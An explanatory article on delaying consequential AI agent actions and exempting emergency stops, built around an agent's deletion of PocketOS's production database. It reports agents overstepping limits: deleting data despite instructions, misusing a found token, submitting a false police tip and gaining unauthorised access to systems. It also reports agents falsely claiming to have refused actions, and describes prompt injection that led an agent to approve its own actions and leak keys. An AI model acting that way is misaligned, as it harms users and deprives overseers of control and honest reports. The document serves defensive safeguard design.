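# Waiting Periods for AI Decisions and the Emergency Stop Exemption

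## Waiting periods and emergency stops: the basic ideas

When an AI system chooses a consequential action, a waiting period delays that action for a fixed time so that someone can examine it and cancel it. An emergency stop is a command that halts a system at once. The two can conflict, because a rule that delays every consequential action would, read literally, also delay the stop. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 shows how a waiting period works and what harm can result without one.

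### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should do no harm. It ran into a login credential that did not match. It then searched for an API token, a digital key that proves a program has permission to act, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. The agent used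 it to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume.

The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so the deletion erased both in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive and its head of solutions within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, rental staff had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping rental companies rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage. That is probably a misreading of Crane's post, where "30+ hours" is the time that had passed when he wrote, with Railway still unable to say whether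 it could recover anything. By then the service was running again, with large gaps in its data.

Railway restored the missing data on Sunday, after a two-day wait. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway recovered everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Abdelwahab, a developer at Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the backups had only looked unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

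Railway already had a remedy for accidents of this kind. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data. The same command sent through the API, the interface that other programs use, erased the data immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the API while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, and asked for help (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and a tired engineer could have made the same mistake. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour wait to deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

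A Railway support thread from July, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), shows that Railway freezes a deleted volume immediately but keeps the data, and emails the account's administrators a link that cancels the deletion. Had this delay applied to PocketOS's volume, Crane, who knew of the problem within ten minutes, would have had more than 47 of the 48 hours left to use the link. PocketOS would probably still have gone offline, since nobody can use a frozen volume, but only for about as long as it took to find the email. Nobody would have needed to reach Railway's chief executive. But 48 hours from a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend could have missed the email.

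### Agents, consequential actions and holds

An AI agent takes actions through software or machines, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI. Agents have caused losses at other companies both before and after the PocketOS incident. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is meant to change anything. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A television production lost a finished season in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks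 before release*.

These are all consequential actions, meaning actions whose harm, if they are wrong, would be large or hard to undo. The second half of that definition needs some care. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the commands available to agents into five classes, from R0, for commands that only read, to R4, which takes in messages sent to outsiders and any command that their classifier does not recognise. Exact restoration, on their account, has three requirements:

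- someone must have recorded the earlier state in full;
- the party that acted must already be able to put that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider may have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The PocketOS deletion met the first requirement, thanks to Railway's backups. It failed the second because Crane could do nothing until Railway stepped in, and the third because rental customers had turned up in the meantime to find their bookings missing. Restoring all the data did not undo that disruption. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe undoing in terms of consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. It also recommends that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have beforehand.

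An action may do serious harm even if someone can compensate for it later, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, which is why the definition uses "or" to make severity a separate criterion. Most of the tools that agents use are harmless by both criteria. Of the 536 in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the draft labels put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that a rule aimed at the hard cases could leave much ordinary work unaffected.

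An action is on hold when an agent or a person has requested it and the system has recorded the request, but it has not yet taken effect. The waiting period is the minimum time the hold must last. A hold passes through several stages, such as notice and review, before the action is executed. During the hold, an otherwise irreversible action can still be reversed. During Railway's 48-hour waiting period, for example, the old data still exist and the customer can restore them without help, which meets the first two of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements.

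A delay works only if it comes before the action becomes irreversible, and when that happens depends on the action. When deleting a storage volume, the provider can freeze the volume immediately and delay only the erasure. An email to a client has no such intermediate step, so the delay must come before it is sent.

### Waiting and consenting

A waiting period requires time to pass before an action is taken, whether or not anyone says anything. It is easy to confuse with another safeguard, the approval gate, which requires a person's consent, however quickly that person gives it.

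GitHub, a service on which programmers store and release code, offers the two as separate settings. In GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, "required reviewers" is the approval gate: a project can name up to six people or teams, and one of them must approve a release before it goes ahead. The "wait timer" is the waiting period, and a project can set it anywhere from one minute to 30 days. A project can switch on either setting, both or neither, and the same four combinations turn up elsewhere:

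- Neither. Railway's API had no gate and no wait before the accident. The manual page for another cloud provider's command, Akamai's *Delete a volume*, warns that the deletion "cannot be undone".
- A wait alone. Storage systems from NetApp move a deleted volume to a recovery queue and keep it there for at least 12 hours by default, without asking for anyone's approval.
- A gate alone. A GitHub project with required reviewers and no timer can release code the second after a reviewer clicks "approve".
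- Both. A customer who deletes a whole project on Railway must confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to reverse it. The gate here is a weak one, since the person who confirms is the person who asked. GitHub lets a project forbid that.

If nobody responds, an action held at an approval gate never happens, but an action in a waiting period goes ahead. In *Deleted data*, a Railway customer, willykleitinho, forgot about two volumes awaiting deletion and asked a day after the deadline whether the data were gone for good, by which time they had been permanently deleted.

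A waiting period therefore depends on someone noticing the hold, and notice can be poor even when the wait itself works. In August 2026 another customer, meirelon, ran Railway's delete command repeatedly because the volume kept appearing in the list (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). Each time, the program printed that it had deleted the volume and didn't mention the 48-hour wait. The dashboard did not show the volume, and the only notice of the hold was an email. This customer wanted the deletion and lost only time, but someone who needed to cancel a deletion would have had the same trouble finding the hold.

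Approval gates also fail in other ways. Casper and colleagues argue that people cannot approve every step when agents carry out long chains of actions. They also report that users who see many confirmation requests start to click through them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue that both Perplexity and Anthropic have named as a central weakness. Software must also enforce the gate. According to Fortune, Replit's agent deleted the database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. PocketOS had likewise written safety rules into its project settings. In both cases the rule was text for a model to read, and no software blocked the command. Crane concluded that destructive commands should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

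### What a wait can buy

The most obvious benefit of a waiting period is time to notice an error. Ten minutes was enough for Crane, and would have been enough for PocketOS if the deletion had been delayed.

A wait also leaves time for new information. The customer in Railway's July support thread was clearing out old volumes and deleted one, then found out that it belonged to a database still in use. The command itself had nothing wrong with it.

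A hold also gives people who are affected by an action, but had no part in requesting it, time to object while the outcome can still change, provided that they hear of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people who never delegated anything to an agent must still have a way to challenge its actions. The rental companies, if asked, could have said that they needed their bookings. But Railway's cancellation link goes only to the account's administrators, so the companies would have had to go through PocketOS.

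The last gain is protection against manufactured urgency, which is pressure invented to make people act before they check. Someone may insist that a payment has to leave within the hour, or that an account must be deleted before an attacker gets in. If the wait is fixed, insisting cannot shorten it. Railway's wait is fixed. When alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, asked the company to remove a volume directly, Railway answered that the window could not be shortened and that its staff had no way to expedite it. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that, unless a project forbids it, an administrator can skip both the reviewers and the timer by pressing "Start all waiting jobs". This is an expedited release, in which a higher authority ends a hold early so that the action can go ahead. It helps people with real deadlines, but it helps people who invent them just as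 much.

### The emergency stop

A waiting period does not stop an agent that is already doing damage with commands that nobody thought to hold. Stopping it requires an emergency stop, a command that halts a system's activity at once and starts nothing new except what the system needs to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm. Casper and colleagues list interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and Anthropic wants its model Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause or stop.

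Emergency stops and waiting periods suit different accidents. No emergency stop would have saved PocketOS, because a single command did all the damage in nine seconds. The agent in Fadilpašić's report deleted 48,000 files at a rate of fewer than 480 a second. If that pace was steady, a person who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of the files.

An emergency stop also differs from cancelling a held action because it interrupts all of the system's work, including the parts nobody has complained about, whereas a cancellation removes only one item from a queue. If people rely on that work, the interruption may itself be a consequential action. A rule that holds consequential actions would then hold the stop too, unless its designers write in an exception.

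The remaining questions are whether an emergency stop should be exempt from the waiting period, so that it takes effect as soon as someone gives the command, and who may give that command. An authorised operator is a person with the standing right to use the emergency stop. A system might let any one authorised operator act alone, or it might require a quorum, a set number of people who must agree before the command takes effect.

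## How a waiting period works, from request to execution

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to clear out old customer accounts and has a 24-hour waiting period for bulk deletions. At 10:00 on Monday, the agent sends the shop's database a request to delete 40,000 accounts. The table follows this request and extends the four states (cooling, ready, executed and cancelled) in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, a web page of suggested designs for controlling AI agents.

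| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The agent has asked for the deletion and the system has recorded the request | Classification |
| Classified | A rule has marked the deletion as consequential | A hold (a harmless action would go ahead at once) |
| On hold | The clock is running and reviewers have received notice; the accounts still work | Cancellation, expedited release or expiry of the wait |
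| Ready | The 24 hours have passed, or someone with higher authority has ended the hold early | Final checks, then execution, cancellation or lapse |
| Cancelled | Someone has objected | Nothing, unless the agent makes a new request |
| Lapsed | The system needed a confirmation and nobody gave one | Nothing, unless the agent makes a new request |
| Executed | The accounts are gone | Recovery, if a copy exists |

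The agent performs only the step in the first row. Other software has to do the rest, because an agent may not observe a hold that it controls. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it.

In *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a separate program that pauses the agent, contacts a person and blocks changes until an answer arrives. The agent cannot opt out. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that sets internet standards, so its numbers are proposals. It is still changing, and one earlier version had only a placeholder for the rules on timeouts.

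The agent must also be unable to reach the controls that reviewers use. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and edit files. When the researchers switched off its protections, instructions planted in a web page got the agent to log in to the prototype's control page and approve its own actions.

Published descriptions of agents often leave these arrangements out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers and other public documents and found that 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools, but only six made clear when someone could step in. The other designers may have had such controls and not described them.

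### Choosing which actions to hold

Magentic-UI uses a component called ActionGuard to decide which actions need the user's approval. The developer gives every type of action one of three labels. If the label is "always irreversible", as for uploading a file, ActionGuard asks the user for approval. If it is "never irreversible", as for scrolling down a page, the action goes ahead. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because a click might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model judges whether each proposed click needs approval.

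ActionGuard is an approval gate, but a system with a waiting period could sort actions the same way and hold the risky ones.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the prototype, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None worked with the default settings. With the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to hand over private keys and search email for one-time login codes. The protections clearly mattered as a group, but the test didn't measure ActionGuard separately from the others, which included a sealed-off environment and a browser without the user's logins. It therefore gives no error rate for the model that judges the middle group.

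They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and two were happy to have more than necessary. Participants wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions. With only 12 people, this is weak evidence at most that the sorting leaned towards caution.

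Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* against letting a language model make the final decision on whether an agent's action is harmless. If the model reads the same untrusted material as the agent, a web page that manipulates the agent into making a payment can also cause the model to classify the payment as harmless. AWS recommends using fixed rules, with an optional model classification that the rules check again.

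Fixed rules need correct labels, and people disagree about how to label tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels with the hints that toolmakers attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels and hints differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 of those, the difference affected whether an agent would have to ask before using the tool. The draft labels were stricter for 20 of them and the hints were stricter for 41. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI assistant and chose a stricter class for 67, so the draft labels may be wrong too.

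Some errors come from judging a command by its name. The AI assistant in that review recommended the "only reads" class for a browser search tool and missed an option that makes the tool write a file. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call a function that changes something. Railway made a similar mistake before the PocketOS accident, when its rule was based on where a deletion came from, regardless of what it would destroy.

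If the classifier mistakes the shop's bulk deletion for a routine action, the deletion runs without a hold and the accounts are gone on Monday morning, however long the waiting period for bulk deletions is. The opposite mistake, holding a routine action, delays work and, if it happens often, makes reviewers less attentive.

### Adding up small actions

The agent could also delete the accounts in batches. If the shop holds only deletions of 1,000 accounts or more, 45 batches of up to 900 would delete all 40,000 without triggering a hold. Programmers often split large jobs into batches for speed, so the agent might do this without trying to evade anything.

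The Delegation Risk Framework suggests adding up a requester's recent actions and applying a longer wait when the total crosses a threshold. The shop would then lose 900 accounts in the first batch, but the second would go on hold because it brings the total to 1,800. The threshold thus limits how many accounts the shop can lose before anyone reviews the deletions. But a total for each requester misses deletions split among several agents, so the shop would do better to count all deletions from the database, whoever requests them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, cite the danger of combining individually safe actions as a reason for hard outer limits, such as caps on spending and on the number of requests.

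Checking totals misses harm that comes from the order of actions. Reading a private file is harmless, and so is opening a web page, but an agent that reads the file and then opens the page could be sending the file's contents to whoever runs the page. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether the agent has read data and, once it has, treats most outgoing requests as irreversible. They replayed recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that requires approval before every write would have stopped 18 of these actions, and the guard would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

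That is a small drawback, but all 11 extra catches depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak. A replay also can't show what the agents or users would have done after a pause.

### Notice, cancellation and early release

Once the deletion is on hold, a reviewer has to be told about it and given enough information to judge it. AWS recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, with the main points first. The shop's reviewers would need the number of accounts, the rule that picked them and a sample to look through. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing harm from agents' tool use, works out the steps that would undo an action, which a reviewer can also inspect before approving it.

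Notice has to reach someone who is at work. In Sato's draft, a reviewer who doesn't respond gets a reminder, after five minutes by default. After three unanswered reminders, the request moves to the next person on a list, who must be notified within 30 seconds. Those times suit a stalled agent that needs a quick answer, but with a 24-hour hold, a reviewer who had gone to lunch would needlessly lose their turn.

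A reviewer may want something between yes and no. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for a third option when an approval request appeared. Sato offers six answers:

- approve the action;
- approve it within stated limits;
- order a different action instead;
- end the agent's session;
- take more time, once per reviewer;
- grant more money or computing resources, where the agent has run short.

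The second answer would let the shop delete only the accounts that nobody has used for five years, say.

Cancelling a request should stay possible until execution begins. Delegation Risk Framework is inconsistent about this. Its table of operations allows cancellation only during the waiting period, but its diagram also allows refusal at the final confirmation. Allowing refusal at that stage is better, since the final reviewer may spot a mistake that earlier reviewers missed. The agent also has to know about the cancellation, or it may take the missing result for a technical fault and send the request again.

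Expedited release is the other way to end a hold. The same framework lets a higher authority shorten the wait but keeps at least five minutes of it, which leaves a last chance to object. The record of a release must identify exactly what the person released. In Sato's draft, the reviewer's digital signature covers the request's number, the answer and the time, but not the details of the action. Anyone relying on the approval must therefore check a second signature, which ties the number to those details. Otherwise an approval for 400 accounts could pass as an approval for 40,000. An approval works only once, and the system rejects and records any attempt to reuse it.

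### When the wait runs out

The system needs a default in case nobody has responded by 10:00 on Tuesday. It can execute the deletion unless someone has cancelled it, or cancel the deletion unless someone has confirmed it.

When nobody is watching, the first default lets mistakes through. An attacker can exploit this by starting the waiting period on the evening before a long holiday. The second default blocks good actions along with bad ones. For the shop, that means storing old accounts for another day or two, but a company that held its payroll under this rule could leave its staff unpaid because one manager was ill. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists a related mistake to avoid: an approval process with no time limit and no fallback, which leaves the agent stuck indefinitely.

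The better default depends on which mistake does more harm. A lapsed deletion can still go ahead after a new request and a new wait, but a wrongful one may be permanent, so deletions should usually need confirmation. The choice is harder for a payment that many people depend on, because missing it also does harm. In that case, the request should go to more people before the deadline, and the default should depend on the harm that would result if nobody responded.

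Most published proposals block the action if no reviewer answers. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to someone else or defaulting to a safe option, typically refusing the action. Delegation Risk Framework requires a final confirmation after the wait. Sato requires the operator to choose in advance what the system does when a reviewer doesn't answer: try the next person, suspend the work, end the session or approve automatically. Sato forbids automatic approval for actions that the operator has marked as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the system may only suspend the work or end the session.

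Sato's draft describes an approval gate, so its clock only sets a time limit for the reviewer to answer, and that limit must be at least 60 seconds. Delegation Risk Framework instead sets minimum waits of 24 hours for critical actions such as deleting data, four hours for large transactions, one hour for publishing content and 15 minutes for minor updates. The times in both documents are untested suggestions.

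### Checking again before execution

The waiting period gives people time to find errors, but a request that was correct when the agent made it can also become wrong during that time. By Tuesday, some of the 40,000 customers may have come back. If 300 of them logged in overnight and placed orders, deleting their accounts would now be a mistake.

The system should therefore check again, just before it acts, whether the agent still has permission, whether the accounts have changed and whether anyone still wants the job done. In Sato's draft, the system tests the action against the rules again after the reviewer approves it, and a refusal at that point overrides the approval. If the agent's task has failed, or someone has suspended or abandoned it during the hold, the session ends and the reviewers are told they can stop. Otherwise an agent with a valid approval could finish work for a project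 that no longer exists.

When a check fails, the system could drop the affected accounts or send the whole request back for review. It can safely drop the 300 returning customers because the reviewers approved a longer list, but adding accounts that became old enough overnight is unsafe because nobody has reviewed them. For a large payment, the system would check the payee's bank details and whether a colleague had already paid the invoice by another route.

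The check and the action also have to happen in one step, or an account could change between them. Databases can do this with a conditional command. Waghmare and Sufi used one to undo an agent's change to a database. The command restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. When someone else had changed the same entry in the meantime, the command left the later value in place. The shop could likewise delete each account only if its last login date still matches the one in the request.

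### Holding the command or delaying its effect

In the example so far, the shop delays the whole command, so every account works normally until Tuesday. It could instead hide the accounts at once and delay only the permanent erasure, an approach programmers call soft deletion. Or it could delete the accounts immediately and keep a snapshot, a copy of the data as it was before the deletion.

Holding the whole command disrupts nothing during the wait, but reviewers then have to spot a mistake by reading the notice and imagining what the deletion would do. With soft deletion, a customer who tries to log in on Monday afternoon finds the account missing and complains while the shop can still restore it. This allows people who never received a notice to uncover the mistake, but it also interrupts their access, and for something like a hospital's records even an hour of interruption may be too much.

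Restoring a snapshot can erase work that people did after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the earlier copy. This erased the later edit in every trial. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both edits changed the same line. Freezing a deleted volume, as Railway does, avoids the problem because nobody can add anything to it during the wait. A snapshot also has to exist before the action starts. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires the system to confirm the copy first, and in their tests the system withheld the edit when it could not make one.

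As with an email, keeping a copy doesn't help with a payment that the recipient can spend at once, so the system has to hold the command itself.

### Deleting an encryption key

Amazon's rules for encryption keys are an example of splitting an action in two. A company can read its encrypted files only while the key exists, so deleting one key can make a whole archive permanently unreadable.

AWS customers can delete these keys only by scheduling the deletion, with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30 days, and the deletion may happen up to 24 hours late. The key stops working when the wait begins. The customer can set an alarm that goes off if any person or program tries to use the key, and can cancel the deletion until the period ends. After that, AWS deletes the key without asking for confirmation. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* explains that a company can also set its own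 minimum by policy, so that an employee can't choose 7 days when the company wants 30.

Disabling a key, by contrast, needs no wait. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* describes it as temporary and easily undone, and says that a disabled key becomes unusable "right away". That usually means within a few seconds, though AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* warns that a change can take several minutes to reach the whole system. A company that suspects a thief is using its key can therefore block further use almost at once, then take a month to decide whether to destroy the key permanently.

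Even so, a mistake may go unnoticed for 30 days. Many services use the main key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts and decrypts the data, so they keep running until they next need the main key. AWS does not track how much data a key has encrypted. If a company opens an archive only once a year, the alarm would probably not go off in time.

Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that anyone may download to encrypt messages. During the wait, people outside AWS can keep using the public half without any warning, and the alarm can't detect this use. Once the private half is gone, nobody can read the messages they encrypted.

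ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key*, a guide to managing these keys through the company's software, says that cancelling a deletion does not switch the key back on, so someone has to enable it separately. The software updates its AWS data every 30 minutes, so a reviewer who relies on it may learn of a hold or a cancellation up to half an hour late.

### Working while an action waits

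An agent can keep working during a 24-hour hold. AWS describes a service that lets an agent acknowledge a request, leave the approval running in the background and report the result later. Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks at once and puts a red dot on those that need an answer. Four of the 12 study participants thought this would make the system's slowness easier to bear. Two had trouble resuming a task after being away, so a hold should come with a short summary of the agent's work so far.

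Sato's draft is stricter. During a hold, the agent may read data and plan its next steps, but the system rejects every change it tries to make in that session. The draft also allows separate holds on separate objects, each with its own state, but doesn't fully specify how the two rules work together. Blocking all changes is simple and safe, but each hold also delays the session's other work, which gives people a reason to hold fewer actions.

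A more precise rule would let the agent do whatever would still be right if someone cancelled the held action. The shop's agent could correct misspelt addresses in accounts it intends to keep. It should not email 40,000 customers that their accounts are gone, or move the database to a smaller server on the assumption that it will fit.

An agent can keep planning while it waits, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) helps to explain why. It can always discard information and plans from its working memory, losing only some time and computation, but it can only partly undo its changes to the world. The agent can therefore plan for both approval and refusal, and act only on the steps that the two plans share. Those steps must still pass the classifier and count towards the running total. Otherwise, an agent waiting for permission to delete 40,000 accounts could delete them in small batches during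 the wait.

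## How long the wait should be

The waits described so far range from 15 minutes for a minor update to 30 days for an encryption key. A longer wait gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it delays every correct action. A simple model with invented numbers shows how to weigh these effects.

### A model of the best wait

Suppose a company holds a certain type of action for D hours. The model needs four other quantities:

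- b, the chance that an action is wrong;
- H, the harm in dollars if a wrong action goes ahead;
- r, the detection rate, which is the chance per hour that someone notices that a held action is wrong (and then cancels it);
- c, the cost in dollars of each hour of waiting.

If the detection rate stays constant, the chance that a mistake is still unnoticed after D hours is e^(−rD), where e is about 2.718. The wait therefore catches a share 1 − e^(−rD) of the wrong actions. Without a wait, the company loses bH per action on average, so its expected gain from waiting is

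bH(1 − e^(−rD)) − cD.

After D hours, further waiting prevents harm at a rate of rbHe^(−rD) dollars an hour. That rate falls over time, because people have already caught most of the mistakes they are going to catch. The company should stop waiting when the rate has dropped to c, which happens at

D = ln(rbH/c)/r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If rbH is no greater than c, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and the best wait is zero. Another way to put this condition uses the average time that someone takes to notice a mistake, which is 1/r. A wait is worthwhile only if the expected harm, bH, exceeds the cost of waiting for that long.

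For example, an action might have a 1% chance of being wrong and cause $1,000,000 of harm if it is, so the expected harm is $10,000. Waiting costs $100 an hour, and people notice a mistake after two hours on average, a detection rate of 0.5 per hour. Then rbH is $5,000, or 50 times c, and the best wait is ln(50)/0.5, about 7.8 hours. That wait costs $780 and has a net gain of about $9,000. With a 24-hour wait, people would catch nearly every mistake, but the net gain would be only $7,600. A wait of more than 100 hours would cost more than the harm it prevented.

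The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes. If waiting costs $20,000 an hour, the best wait is zero. If the detection rate is zero, the gain is −cD, so any wait loses money.

| Change | Best wait | Wrong actions caught | Expected gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 hours | 98% | $9,000 |
| Harm of $10 million | 12.4 hours | 99.8% | $98,600 |
| 0.1% chance of being wrong | 3.2 hours | 80% | $480 |
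| 12 minutes to notice a mistake (r = 5) | 1.2 hours | 99.8% | $9,900 |
| 20 hours to notice a mistake (r = 0.05) | 32.2 hours | 80% | $4,800 |
| 100 hours to notice a mistake (r = 0.01) | None | None | None |
| Waiting costs $20,000 an hour | None | None | None |

Making the harm ten times larger adds less than five hours to the best wait. The detection rate matters more. As detection gets slower, the best wait grows to a maximum of bH/(ec), about 37 hours in this example, and then shrinks to zero, because people would find problems too rarely to justify the cost of waiting.

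When waiting costs little and people are slow to notice mistakes, the best wait can be very long. If waiting costs $1 an hour and people take 100 hours to notice a mistake, the best wait is 19 days. This probably applies to deleting an old encryption key, since keeping it costs little and a mistake may stay hidden for weeks, so Amazon's range of 7 to 30 days is plausible.

Faster detection is better than a longer wait where a company can achieve it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company hardly needs a wait for mistakes that such a classifier recognises, but the detection rate for the ones it misses is as low as before.

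### When the assumptions fail

The model's least realistic assumption is probably the constant detection rate, since reviewers don't work around the clock. If an agent requests the action at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 7.8-hour wait costs $780 and ends before 2 a.m. on Saturday, before anyone has reviewed the request. Extending the wait to Monday afternoon, when reviewers have had their 7.8 hours, costs about $7,100 and still leaves a net gain of $2,700. But if waiting cost $200 an hour, the weekend alone would cost more than the expected harm, and the company would do better to put someone on call or let the action go ahead. It is therefore safer to count only the hours when a reviewer is on duty.

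This may also explain why Railway waits 48 hours even though PocketOS's founder knew of the deletion within ten minutes. With detection that fast and the other numbers unchanged, the best wait would be about an hour, so most of the 48 hours is useful only when nobody is watching the system.

Mistakes also differ in how easy they are to spot. If half of the wrong actions were impossible to spot from the notice, the best wait would fall to 6.4 hours and the gain to about $4,200. If all of them can be spotted but some are harder than others, reviewers catch the easy ones early, and an average detection rate overstates how many they will catch in the later hours.

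The harm, H, should include only what the company can't repair afterwards. If it could repair 90% of the damage, H would be $100,000 and the best wait would be 3.2 hours. H should also include harm to other people, which a company choosing its own wait has a reason to leave out.

The harm from waiting may not build up at a steady rate either. Holding a payment that is due at noon does almost no harm until noon and perhaps a great deal afterwards, and in some settings delay is dangerous from the first minute. If the rules allow expedited release, a reviewer can avoid further harm from waiting by approving an action early.

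Reviewers can also cancel correct actions. If they cancelled 5% of them, and each mistaken cancellation cost $20,000, the company would lose about $990 per action, which is more than the wait itself costs. The model also leaves out any effect of the delay on people's judgement, which is a question for experiments. People may prepare requests less carefully when they know someone will have time to check them, which would raise b.

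### The false tip in Philadelphia

The detection rate is hard to know in advance and can be very low. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

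Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases "minimal", though the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

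If 72 days were the average time to notice such a mistake, a 24-hour wait would catch 1.4% of them and a one-week wait 9%. Catching half would take a 50-day wait. With the expected harm and hourly cost of the original example, the best wait would be zero, since 72 days of waiting would cost $172,800 to avoid an expected harm of $10,000. One case can't establish an average, but even if the true average were ten days, a wait of a day or two would catch very few of these mistakes.

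However, the 72 days are how long Anthropic took to find the tip in its records after the model had sent it. A reviewer who saw the form before it was sent, and knew that a language model had written it, would probably have recognised the eyewitness account as false within a minute. A short wait could therefore have worked if the system had shown the form to a reviewer, while a month's delay that alerted no one would probably have failed. The system would also have needed to classify the form as consequential, which a rule copied from the model's instructions might not have done.

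A more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further case as severe. People spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 1.5 million hours.

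### How many holds people can review

The detection rate used so far does not depend on how many actions are on hold. In practice it does, because reviewers divide their time among them. Suppose a company has 200 holds a day and each takes ten minutes to examine, which adds up to about 33 hours of work. Three reviewers who each spend six hours a day on it can do 18 hours of work, enough for 108 holds, or 54%. The other 92 get no review, so their detection rate is zero unless someone else happens to notice a mistake.

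A company could reach 200 holds a day while holding only a small share of its agents' actions. The software company Cosmic, summarising Anthropic's research on agents in use, reports that 0.8% of their actions appear irreversible. At that rate, a company that held only irreversible actions would reach 200 holds if its agents took 25,000 actions a day.

Lengthening the wait doesn't solve this problem, because the same amount of work arrives the next day. *SARC* (2026), a design for building rules into agent systems, applies queueing theory to the problem. Utilisation is the work arriving divided by the work the reviewers can do, and here it is 1.85. Whenever utilisation is 1 or more, the expected time in the queue grows without limit.

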